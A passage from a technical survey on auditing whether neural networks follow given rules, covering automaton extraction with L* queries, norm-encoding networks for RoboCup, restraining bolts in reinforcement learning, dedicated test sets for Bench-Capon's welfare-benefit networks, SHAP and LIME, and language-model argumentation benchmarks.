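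The circularity is less of a problem for an audit than it first appears, because the network accepts or rejects the same strings however anyone divides its state space into boxes. If an extracted automaton gets the network's behavior wrong, the two will disagree on some string, and an auditor can search for it. The objection has more force against claims about implementation, since finding a box for each state of the given automaton doesn't show that the network computes with those states. Kolen accepts that none of this need matter to someone who wants an automaton and will discard the network, which is what Zhou calls extraction "using" neural networks.

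One reply is that suitable networks do contain the automaton. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organize its states to mimic those of the smallest automaton that performs it. This result applies only to a network already doing a finite-state computation, and whether it is doing one is part of what the auditor wants to know. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can become true finite automata if trained long enough. Das and Mozer grouped states during training, treating the network's state as one of a finite set blurred by noise, so their method does not apply to a network that is already trained.

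Other researchers changed the extraction method. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied the program CrySSMEx to a language-prediction network in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. CrySSMEx groups states by what they do instead of where they lie, which is much closer to the definition Kolen insisted on. Vahed and Omlin (2004) abandoned grouping and learned the automaton only from the network's inputs and outputs, in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

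### Learning the automaton from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) combined the two approaches in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They built the automaton from the network's answers to queries, and grouped the network's internal states only to find where the automaton was wrong.

The learning algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string is in the language, and the network's decision to accept or reject the string gives the result. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and must return a counterexample if it isn't. For a network that follows the no-two-0s rule, L\* would proceed like this.

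1. It queries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L\* proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 00, which the network rejects.
3. L\* now tests each beginning of a string both as it stands and with an extra 0 on the end. The empty string and 0 are both accepted, but adding a 0 makes the second one unacceptable, so they must lead to different states. The string 00 is rejected either way, which gives a third state.
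4. It fills in the remaining transitions with more membership queries and proposes the three-state automaton in the table above.

The equivalence query is the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues begin with all the network's states in a single group. They trace the network and the proposed automaton in parallel, on shorter strings first, and look for two kinds of conflict.

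If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, and the program returns it to L\*. The other conflict arises when two strings put the network in the same group but put the automaton in different states. Because L\* always builds an automaton with no redundant states, there must be an ending that the automaton accepts after one string and rejects after the other. The program adds that ending to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network and the automaton classify either extended string differently, that string is a counterexample. If the network matches the automaton on both, it also accepts one and rejects the other, so the group was too coarse and the program splits it.

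For example, adding the ending 0 to the strings 1 and 0 gives 10, which the network accepts, and 00, which it rejects, so the network's states after 1 and 0 don't belong in one group. Each split normally adds one group, but the program makes the first split finer, cutting along up to ten dimensions, so that it doesn't settle too early on a very small automaton.

This answers much of Kolen's objection. A bad grouping can make the program stop too soon, but it cannot create a false counterexample or add an automaton state that the network's answers don't support. As Weiss and colleagues say, stopping does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent. In 54 trials on networks trained on random automata, the program recovered the exact target 36 times, but it once accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network badly. Proving that a rule holds on every input requires other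 methods, discussed later with aircraft collision avoidance.

On networks trained on ten-state automata, the program took at most 30 seconds, and the automata it extracted agreed with the networks on more than 99% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's fixed-box method with q = 2 had 2^50 possible boxes for even the smallest of these networks. It did not finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced over 60,000 states.

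### Violations in networks with perfect scores

For an audit, the most useful results came from networks that appeared to have learned their rule perfectly. Weiss and colleagues trained one to recognize simple email addresses, and it correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The program then found the following strings that the network misclassified, each within a few seconds.

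| String | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `25.net` | accept | reject |
| `5x.nem` | accept | reject |
| `2hs.net` | accept | reject |

None of these strings contains an @ sign. The test missed them because the researchers drew it from the same source as the training set and made invalid addresses by altering valid ones. Random sampling found no violation in 400 seconds, which is unsurprising because the 38 permitted characters make about three billion six-character strings, and only a few of them look like `25.net`.

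The program never extracted a usable automaton from this network. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, probably because no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. The search still found violations, but the auditor has to check each counterexample against the given rule. Four of the seven counterexamples were strings the network had classified correctly, and they showed only that the proposed automaton was wrong. An auditor who already has the rule as an automaton could skip L\* and submit that automaton to the equivalence query, and then every counterexample would be a violation.

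Two other networks learned to accept strings with balanced parentheses, again with perfect scores on about 44,600 training strings. No finite automaton can follow this rule to every depth of nesting, so L\* could only propose automata that followed it to a limited depth. Each counterexample raised the limit by one. With one of the networks, the program reached depth eight and then, in about eleven seconds, found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling reached only depth two and found no such string. Weiss and colleagues call cases like these "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores.

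### Nested brackets and transformers

Researchers are still studying the gap between what a recurrent network can represent and what it learns. In *Bridging Neural and Symbolic Computation*, Dave, Kifer and colleagues (2025) examine this gap for Dyck languages, the family that includes balanced parentheses, and for counter languages, which require keeping count of symbols. They argue that earlier work concentrated on what these networks can express in theory, and they focus on what training produces. The gap should matter to an auditor too, because showing that a network can represent a rule doesn't show that it implements the rule.

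Transformers are harder to fit into this framework. L\* needs only answers to queries, so it can in principle run on a transformer that accepts or rejects strings, but the equivalence query is hard to answer. A recurrent network's next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol, so the program can trace it alongside an automaton. A transformer can use every earlier symbol, so its activations at one position do not by themselves determine what comes next. An auditor can group those activations, but has to keep the whole string to continue from any of them.

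L\* is also hard to scale to language models because it tests every symbol from every state it has found. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, even ten states and five test endings require 2.5 million queries. L\* also requires consistent answers, but a language model that samples its output can give different answers to the same query. For transformers, studying the circuit directly can be more practical. Gray did this in 2026 with the small transformers that recovered a missing line of the "exclusive or" table.

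## A football robot's network given obligations and permissions

The automata in the previous section sort strings by whether they belong to a language. Laws and codes of conduct are more complicated because people can break them, they have exceptions, and they often include instructions for what to do after a breach. In *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2012) built rules of this kind into a network. They started with the 2007 rulebook of RoboCup, a football competition for robots, and added directions from a coach, for a total of 29 rules. The network's inputs describe the situation on the pitch, and its outputs list what the robot ought to do or avoid.

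### Norms as pairs

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a situation. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), which means "in situation a, x ought to be the case". One of the coach's directions is (has the ball and an opponent is approaching, pass). A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. If a norm always applies, the input a is always true, as in (always, do not hit an opponent).

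In ordinary logic, any statement follows from itself. Input/output logic drops this principle, because the fact that a robot is touching an opponent doesn't make touching obligatory. N-CILP, the program that Boella and colleagues wrote, also doesn't automatically treat obligations as facts. A robot that ought to pass may not have passed yet, so the obligation to pass shouldn't trigger a norm about what to do after a pass. Keeping facts and obligations separate suits a network, which already has separate input and output units.

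Norms can also conflict, and a priority determines which one prevails. Boella and colleagues use priorities to handle exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, players must not use their hands, but an exception allows the goalkeeper to do so inside its own area. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once a norm is broken. The robot must not hit an opponent, but if a collision is unavoidable, it must minimise the impact. Without a priority, a robot in a collision would receive both instructions, including one it can no longer follow.

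### A norm as a hidden unit

N-CILP extends CILP, an earlier system by Artur d'Avila Garcez and colleagues. Like KBANN, CILP turns rules into starting weights. N-CILP builds a network with one hidden layer as follows.

1. Split the norms until each has a list of conditions joined by "and", and a single obligation.
2. Create an input unit for each condition and an output unit for each obligation. A prohibition gets its own output unit, so "do not hit an opponent" is a unit that switches on.
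3. Create one hidden unit for each norm, with positive links from its conditions and a positive link to its obligation.
4. For each priority, find the conditions that appear only in the stronger norm. Add each of them to the weaker norm as an "unless" condition, with a negative link to the weaker norm's hidden unit.

In the collision example, step 4 turns the weaker norm into "unless an impact is happening, do not hit an opponent". To illustrate with invented numbers that are not from the paper, suppose both hidden units have a threshold of 0.5. The "do not hit" unit has a weight of 1 on an input that is always on, and a priority link of −1 from the impact input. The "minimise impact" unit has a weight of 1 on the impact input.

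| Priority link | Impact? | "Do not hit" unit | "Minimise impact" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no | 1, fires | 0, silent |
| −1 | yes | 1 − 1 = 0, silent | 1, fires |
| −0.4 | no | 1, fires | 0, silent |
| −0.4 | yes | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, fires | 1, fires |

If training weakens the link to −0.4, both obligations fire during a collision. Nothing changes in any other situation, so a test without collisions would miss the fault.

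Leaving collisions out of the training data would not protect the norm either. Backpropagation changes a link in proportion to its input, so the priority link would stay at −1 if the impact input were always 0. But training could still raise the unit's other weight from 1 to 1.6, since that makes "do not hit" fire more strongly in ordinary play. In a collision, the unit's weighted inputs would then sum to 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and it would fire as it does with the weakened link. An auditor therefore has to check the whole sum, even when the priority link has not changed.

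### What the soundness result covers

Boella and colleagues prove that N-CILP can turn any set of norms written as a suitable logic program into a network that computes exactly what the program prescribes. As with KBANN, the guarantee no longer holds once training changes the weights.

The proposition also starts from the logic program, so an error in translating the norms into that program would carry over into the network. Step 4, applied literally, makes such an error with the goalkeeper. The permission to use hands requires being the goalkeeper and being inside the area, so the ban on using hands gains two "unless" conditions, and either one is enough to lift it. A field player inside the area could then handle the ball, and so could a goalkeeper anywhere on the pitch. The paper states that rewriting priorities in this way preserves the program's meaning, but it gives no proof, and this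 example seems to contradict it. A correct translation would need two copies of the ban, one for players who are not the goalkeeper and one for players outside the area.

Weaker links would also fix the problem in the constructed network. A link of −0.4 from each condition would work, although the same weight broke the collision norm. A player who meets only one condition would leave the sum at 0.6, so the ban would still apply. A goalkeeper inside the area meets both, which would reduce the sum to 0.2 and lift the ban.

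### Whole cases and single outputs

In the first experiment, Boella and colleagues built 20 of the 29 rules into a network and trained it on examples that followed all 29. They compared this network with one of the same size that started from random weights. They then repeated the experiment with more rules built in, adding two at a time. They measured all the scores on unseen cases, using tenfold cross-validation.

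| Network, after training | Whole cases right | Single outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 5.13% | 45.25% |
| 20 rules built in | 5.38% | 49.19% |
| Most rules built in (best scores) | 91.18% | 98.01% |

The whole-case score is the share of cases in which every output is correct, and the single-output score is the share of correct outputs across all cases. *Embedding Normative Reasoning into Neural Symbolic Systems*, an earlier account of the same experiments by Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, explains why they report both. Their networks had 16 outputs. If a network gets 15 right in one case and all 16 right in another, it scores 50% on whole cases but 31 out of 32, or about 97%, on single outputs. They think the single-output score better reflects such a small error.

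The single-output score is reasonable for measuring how much a network has learned, but the whole-case score is more useful for an audit, since one wrong obligation can be enough to make the robot break a norm. The single-output score also counts outputs that are correctly left off. If only two of the 16 obligations applied in each case, a network that never switched on any output would score 87.5% on single outputs and 0% on whole cases.

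The best single-output score, 98.01%, means an average of 0.32 wrong outputs per case. All of these errors fall in the 8.82% of cases that were not wholly right. If both best scores came from the same set of networks, the average failed case had between three and four wrong outputs, so the errors were not mostly near misses.

However, neither score shows which norm failed. To find that out, an auditor would need to score each norm separately over the situations where it applies.

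The improvement from 5.38% to 91.18% is also weak evidence about whether the given norms survived. Most of the rules were built in, so the network had little left to learn and might have scored about as well without training. The paper gives no scores from before training, which an auditor would need for comparison.

The score of 49.19% with 20 rules is more worrying. If each output is either on or off, random guessing would score about the same, yet this network followed 20 norms exactly before training. Training may well have damaged some of them. N-CILP sets the number of hidden units by the number of rules built in, so the nine new rules had to share units that already carried norms. Boella and colleagues recognised the risk of forgetting and included the known rules in the training examples. But they did not report separate scores for the old and new rules, so the cause of the low score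 remains unclear.

### Learning what to do after a violation

Another experiment tested contrary-to-duty obligations. Boella and colleagues left out the priorities for three of them, so the untrained network gave the robot both the original obligation and the fallback. They trained the network on a mixture of normal situations and situations that called for the fallback, then tested it only on the second kind.

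| Situation | Cases right |
|---|---|
| A collision is unavoidable, so minimise the impact | 95% |
| The robot is touching an opponent, so end the contact | 93% |
| The robot is handling the ball when it should not be | 87% |

These figures are more useful to an auditor than the overall scores because each concerns a particular norm in the situation where it matters, much like the dedicated test sets in the next section. They also show that training can create a missing priority from examples, but not that a priority set in advance survives training, since the researchers had removed the relevant ones.

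The tests also left out normal play. A network that never produced "do not hit an opponent" could still pass the collision test if it produced "minimise impact" during collisions. To rule this out, the auditor would have to check that the network still produces the original obligation when there is no collision.

Suppressing the original obligation also hides violations of it, a problem the researchers had pointed out two years earlier. *On the Relationship between I-O Logic and Connectionism* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, 2010) uses a standard example from the logic of norms: a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Once the fence exists, the network outputs only "white", so its output doesn't show that the owner has broken the first norm. The paper therefore adds a "violation" output for each norm. One switches on if there is a fence, and another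 if there is a fence that isn't white. These outputs would help an auditor, but training could alter them like any other part of the network.

### Permissions and the missing extraction step

N-CILP treats anything that is not forbidden as permitted and has no separate units for permissions. It encodes a permission only by adding "unless" conditions to the prohibition it overrides. The goalkeeper's permission therefore exists only as negative links into the unit for "do not use hands". If training weakens those links enough, the goalkeeper loses the permission, but there is no permission unit that would show the loss.

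When the "do not use hands" output stays off for a goalkeeper in its area, the permission may be working, or training may have erased the ban for every player. An auditor can tell which by testing a field player in the same place, and should also test the goalkeeper outside the area.

Extracting norms from the trained network would have made such changes easier to spot. In *Neural Symbolic Architecture for Normative Agents*, Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2011) planned a loop in which they would use the trained network to update the written norms, then build a new network from those norms. An extraction method for CILP networks already existed, but the 2012 paper left extraction to future work and tested the trained networks only through their outputs. No later paper appears to have extracted norms from a trained N-CILP network. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*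 (2026) extracts norms and their possible exceptions, but from observed behaviour rather than weights.

### Restraining bolts

More recent work on norms often uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with numerical rewards. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced a method for safety constraints called the restraining bolt, after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It adds a reward whenever the agent's behaviour satisfies a given logical formula.

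Norms that apply only in certain situations cause trouble for this method, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) showed in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Their agent is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. If a norm forbids taking wood from trees, the merchant satisfies it at every step spent away from a tree, and so can collect rewards by stalling. On one small map, the reward had to be above 103.1 to make obeying better than taking the wood, but below 60.0 to make reaching the market better than stalling. No reward meets both conditions, so the researchers switched to penalties for violations and called the result a normative restraining bolt.

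For each norm, the designer writes down what counts as a violation, and a program converts this description into a finite automaton like those in the previous section. The automaton reads a description of each step and reaches a final state when the agent breaks the norm. This triggers a penalty, and the automaton resets to detect further violations. The rule is kept separate from what the agent learns, so it remains readable and training cannot alter it.

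In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) added a way to rank norms and calculate the penalties that enforce the ranking. They prove that the best strategy under these penalties minimises violations in order of priority, with later violations counting for less. Like N-CILP's proposition, this result covers an ideal case, and a particular training run may not find the best strategy.

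They checked the trained agents by plotting their routes on the map and their average rewards. One merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. It crossed the one dangerous area that blocked its way but avoided a second, although the route through the second offered more resources. Another merchant had a contrary-to-duty obligation to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area, and it did so. These routes are easy to inspect, but each shows only the situations the agent reached. The agent also learned a separate table for each norm, which estimates the future violations that would follow from each action. An auditor could examine these tables one norm at a time.

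Tables like these are impractical in larger environments. Calculating the penalties for the sunset and danger norms alone took about two and a half hours. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore trained neural networks to play the arcade game Pac-Man. They dropped the separate tables and checked compliance by counting violations over 10,000 games for each of 20 trained networks per setting.

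One set of norms forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts but permitted eating the blue one. The researchers trained the networks with two standard methods, DQN and PPO, and counted how often the networks used the permission.

| Training | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Permitted ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without norms | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| DQN with norms | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| PPO without norms | 1.82 | 1.82 |
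| PPO with norms | 0.02 | 0.73 |

PPO committed fewer violations, but it used the permission less than half as often as before, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. To some extent, it had turned a ban with an exception into a general ban. Counting violations cannot detect this change, because not using a permission isn't a violation.

Contrary-to-duty obligations also need care, because an agent that never breaks the original norm never has to follow the fallback. In another setting, a higher-priority norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early in the game, which forced it to break the ban on eating ghosts and then stop for one turn. The PPO networks ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to stop 0.0032 times per game, or roughly three times for every thousand ghosts. This is strong evidence of compliance, because the fallback applied more than 10,000 times in each network's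 games.

All these counts depend on correct labels for each step, such as "Pac-Man has eaten the blue ghost". Neufeld and colleagues assume these labels are available and suggest that an image-recognition system could supply them in practice. If that system missed a violation, the agent would not be penalised for it in training, and an audit using the same labels would miss it too.

The counts also measure whether Pac-Man complied with the rules, not whether the network implements them. The paper reports no intervention to test implementation, although one would be fairly easy because the network receives each automaton's current state as an input. An experimenter could change that input to indicate that Pac-Man had already eaten the required ghost, then check whether he stopped pursuing one.

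## A welfare-benefit network tested one rule at a time

To score each rule separately, an auditor needs cases in which only that rule decides the answer. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) built such cases for three networks that decided claims for a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners. All three were about 99% accurate, but two would have paid the benefit to people of almost any age who met the other conditions.

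### Six conditions and 52 irrelevant inputs

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant is eligible only if all six conditions hold:

1. The claimant is at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
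5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient.

Bench-Capon invented the benefit because the full rules in a real area of law may be unknown, which would leave nothing to judge the network against. Eligibility depends on 12 inputs, and he added 52 "noise" inputs that don't affect it.

Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, and each group was certain to fail one particular condition. A program filled in the remaining inputs at random, so most ineligible cases failed several conditions. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers. On 2,000 new cases generated in the same way, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% respectively.

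Bench-Capon then kept the other five conditions satisfied and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100, for men and for women. A dedicated test set consists of cases like these, in which only one condition decides the outcome. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at age 60 for women and 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age. The three-layer network responded to age, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest overall score. When he varied the distance and the type of patient, the output of all three networks stayed close to 1.

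### How a network can score 99% without two of the rules

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with simple arithmetic. If random values fail any given condition half the time, a network that checks only whether the claimant is the spouse will reject the 200 cases designed to fail that condition and the half of the other 1,000 that fail it by chance. Each further condition it checks catches half of the cases that remain.

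| Conditions the network applies | Ineligible cases it rejects, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| One | 200 + 500 = 700 |
| Two | 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 |
| Three | 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 |
| Four | 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175 |

A network that applies four conditions therefore wrongly accepts only 25 ineligible cases. It also accepts all 1,200 eligible ones, so it classifies 2,375 of 2,400 cases correctly, or about 99%.

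The real accuracy may be even higher. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) gives the range of each input in its reconstruction of the data. Capital runs from 0 to £10,000, so a random value fails the capital condition about 70% of the time, and random contributions fail the contribution condition about 81% of the time. With these ranges, a network that ignored only age and distance would misclassify about six cases in 2,400.

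Bench-Capon checked his explanation with test data in which every ineligible case failed exactly one condition. The scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. Ignoring two conditions explains only part of this drop. If half the test cases were eligible, as in his training data, a network that applied the other four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%. The networks must therefore have accepted many claimants who failed only one of those four. Perhaps they added up evidence, so that several failures led to a rejection but one often did not. Bench-Capon published no separate tests of those four conditions, so it is unclear which of them the networks applied poorly.

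### Retraining on cases that fail only one condition

He then trained the networks on data in which each ineligible case failed a single condition. The three-layer network never got much above 80%. The other two scored 99.25% and 99.00% on the original test, almost the same as before, but now reached 97.91% and 98.08% on the single-failure test.

The networks now followed the rules more closely, but still made some errors. The distance condition was almost exact for in-patients, but visitors of out-patients qualified from about 40 miles instead of 50. The five-year gap between women and men was right, but women qualified at 45 instead of 60 and men at 50 instead of 65.

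A network can make an error that large and still score 98%. If half the test cases were eligible, those that failed on age made up one-twelfth of the test. If their ages were spread evenly from 0 upwards, about a quarter of them fell within the 15-year gap. Those cases were about 2% of the whole test, which is roughly the networks' error rate. A real benefits office would hear from many people in their fifties and very few children, so a network used there would make this mistake much more often. Bench-Capon thought that real claimants would probably fail only one or two conditions, and narrowly, although he did not consider the argument conclusive. An auditor should therefore include many test cases close to each threshold.

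### Recovering the rules without knowing them

Bench-Capon also tried to derive the rules from a network by reversing the task. He trained a network with eligibility as its input and the 64 factors as its outputs. An output near 0.5 meant that eligibility revealed little about that factor. The output was 0.995 for being the patient's spouse and 0.016 for being absent from the UK. Of the 12 factors with outputs furthest from 0.5, 10 were relevant.

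But two noise inputs ranked above sex, and distance and patient type had values of 0.56 and 0.409. An eligible claimant can live at any distance and visit either type of patient, so neither factor means much on its own. The reversed network also seems to describe the data better than it describes the networks under test. It gave age a value of 0.779, close to the average age of eligible claimants on a scale from 0 to 1, although two of the original networks barely responded to age.

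Bench-Capon concluded that judging a network's rationale, meaning the reasons behind its decisions, requires independent knowledge of the rules. Neither the scores nor the raw weights had shown that two conditions were missing, and he found this out because he knew which conditions to look for.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a network will discover unknown rules in past cases, but less so for an auditor, who already has the given rules and can build a test set for each condition. However, the auditor can't tell from those rules what else the network may have learned. If a network rejected all claimants with a high value on one noise input, an age test that kept this input low would not reveal the problem. The auditor should therefore also vary the inputs that the rules never mention.

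### More data or better-chosen data

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. They generated the data, trained the networks and tested them 50 times, and built dedicated test sets of 40,000 cases each for age and distance. The table gives average accuracy for the network with one hidden layer. "Mixed" means that ineligible training cases could fail several conditions, and "single" means each failed exactly one.

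| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Always answering "eligible" would score 50% on the distance test, so the first network had learned essentially nothing about distance. On the age test, the network scored below the 57.5% it would have gotten by always answering "ineligible".

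The two middle rows matter most for an audit. The network trained on 50,000 mixed cases scores almost four percentage points higher on the ordinary test, but the network trained on 2,400 single-failure cases follows the age and distance rules far better. Someone who chose between them by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that breaks these two rules more often.

Steging and colleagues also tried a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no noise inputs. Networks trained on 50,000 cases of either kind scored about 98% or more on every test, so networks of this size can represent both conditions. In the full problem, training on the mixed data did little to make them learn these conditions.

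Other learning methods had trouble with different conditions. The 2023 paper by Steging and colleagues describes HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions. HeRo's rules for the benefit were reportedly highly accurate, yet they never mentioned contributions. An auditor therefore can't assume that only the complicated-looking conditions need testing. Even the replication had dedicated test sets for only two of the six conditions.

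### Dutch tort law

A shorter 2021 paper by Steging and colleagues, also called *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, turns this approach into a method with three steps:

1. Measure the system's ordinary accuracy, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to design dedicated test sets for selected parts of the rules.
3. Measure how well the system does on each set.

The researchers compare this to unit testing, in which programmers test one component of a program at a time. They applied the method to the part of Dutch law that says when someone must repair damage they have caused. Their version of the law has five conditions and ten yes-or-no inputs, which gives 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair.

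One condition is that the act must be imputable to the person. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or common opinion. The test set for this condition has 128 cases, and the act is imputable in 112 of them.

Networks trained on 500 cases, about 35% of the possible cases, scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test and 91% to 94% on the imputability set. But a network that always answered "yes, there is a duty" would get 112 of the imputability set's 128 cases right, or 87.5%. The three-layer network averaged 91.45%, which is only about five more correct answers than that.

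The 16 cases in which the act was not imputable are much more revealing. The output there should have been 0, but the paper gives the three-layer network's mean output as 0.875. That mean would suggest 14 wrong answers out of 16, while the accuracy figure implies about 11, possibly because the mean comes from a single network instead of all 50. On either figure, the networks wrongly predicted a duty in most of these cases.

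In a later talk, *Responsible AI*, Steging gave the Matthews correlation for this test as 0.2582. This measure is 1 when every answer is right and about 0 when the answers are no better than chance, so always answering "yes" scores no better than guessing.

The ordinary test could hardly have detected the problem. Of the 912 cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Cases without a duty made up half of the ordinary test, so getting all 16 kinds wrong would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. The training data had the same weakness, since only about four of its 500 cases would be expected to fail on imputability alone.

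The "yes" answers in the dedicated set are also weaker evidence than they look, because the networks may have memorized them. The training set's reported coverage works out at 362 different cases, which is exactly the sum of all 112 cases with a duty and 250 without one. If the researchers drew it that way, the networks had already seen every imputability case whose correct answer was "yes". An auditor should report accuracy separately for cases that meet the condition and cases that fail it, and check how many of each were in the training data.

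### What SHAP and LIME found

SHAP and LIME are widely used tools that score how much each input influences a network's answer. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records how the network responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It estimates how much each input moves the output, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs.

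Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied both tools to the welfare-benefit networks. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases, sex and patient type were not among SHAP's 20 most influential inputs, and distance scored about the same as noise. These results would have given an auditor good reason to suspect that the network was not following the age and distance rules.

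For the network trained on 50,000 mixed cases, however, SHAP gave high scores to every relevant input except sex. The low score for sex was reasonable, because sex affects eligibility only between the ages of 60 and 64. These scores revealed no problem, although the same network got only 60% on the age test and 64% on the distance test. The LIME results did not contradict SHAP's.

A high SHAP or LIME score shows that an input affects the answer, but not that it affects it as the rule requires. A network that paid women from 45 would still depend heavily on age. The researchers also ran the tools on ordinary test cases, where age and distance seldom decide the outcome. SHAP and LIME are probably more useful for finding inputs that influence the answer but shouldn't, which dedicated test sets can miss.

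### Repairing the rules

Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, later added a fourth step to the method, in which the network is retrained on cases chosen to correct its weaknesses and then tested again. They tried this on artificial cases under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had helped break the article down into five issues that depend on 32 yes-or-no facts. In this model, there is a violation only if all five issues are true.

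The original network had a Matthews correlation of 0.995 on the ordinary test, but 0.931 on the third issue and 0.949 on the fifth, the two most complex. The researchers retrained it with cases in which at most one issue was false. The scores on those two issues rose to 0.983 and 0.991, and the ordinary score rose slightly.

Tailored training helped most when there were few training cases. It also improved the ordinary score when the researchers had corrupted the training data by reversing fewer than about 30% of the facts. But tailored training can make other answers worse, so every rule needs a retest afterwards. In the welfare-benefit replication, switching to single-failure cases with the smaller training set lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.97% to 96.13%. Real judgments are also difficult to use, because experts have to read each one and identify the relevant facts by hand.

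### Testing a written rule in language models

A language model can receive its rule in the prompt. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) told models to believe each witness unless someone else testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, the model should not believe Alice. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, it should believe Alice again. A program generates puzzles of any length with new names and statements, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering published answers.

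The researchers tested seven models from 2024, all since superseded. In the simplest puzzles, each new witness accuses the previous one, so the answer is "yes" for an odd number of witnesses and "no" for an even number. OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost perfect with two witnesses but did badly on every longer chain whose answer was "no". It scored 72% overall and would have scored much higher on a test with only odd-length chains.

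OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 of the simple puzzles it received. In some answers it cited the odd-even pattern as a justification. Counting witnesses gives the right answer on every simple chain, but it is a different procedure from the given rule and fails when several witnesses accuse the same person.

The harder puzzles included such cases, and o1-preview got 22 of 262 wrong, each time answering "yes" when the answer was "no". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87% on the full set of harder puzzles, lower than the 91% it would have scored by always answering "no".

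Steging and colleagues also shuffled the order of the statements, which doesn't affect the correct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 52% to 75%, apparently because it tended to accept whichever statement came first. For other written rules, an auditor can likewise change details that are irrelevant under the rule and see whether the answers change.

The rest of the prompt can matter too. *Investigating Expert-Based Prompt Engineering for Legal Entailment Tasks* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegien, 2026) tested additions such as legal guidelines, dictionary definitions and a worked example. Smaller models did better on average with more additions, but the best selection depended on the model and the task. An auditor should therefore test a written rule inside the full prompt the model will receive in use.

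## Decision trees learned by querying a network, and how they can hide a violation

Dedicated test sets check only the conditions an auditor thinks to test. A decision tree that imitates the whole network could also reveal rules nobody expected, and a person can read a small tree in a few minutes. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented in 1995, builds such a tree by querying the network and recording its outputs. Like other pedagogical methods, it does not use the network's weights.

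The tree is a surrogate for the network, so its value to an audit depends on where the two disagree. A company can also search for a tree that leaves out its network's violations.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat tree extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network supplies the labels. Their algorithm, TREPAN, would work as follows on one of Bench-Capon's welfare-benefit networks.

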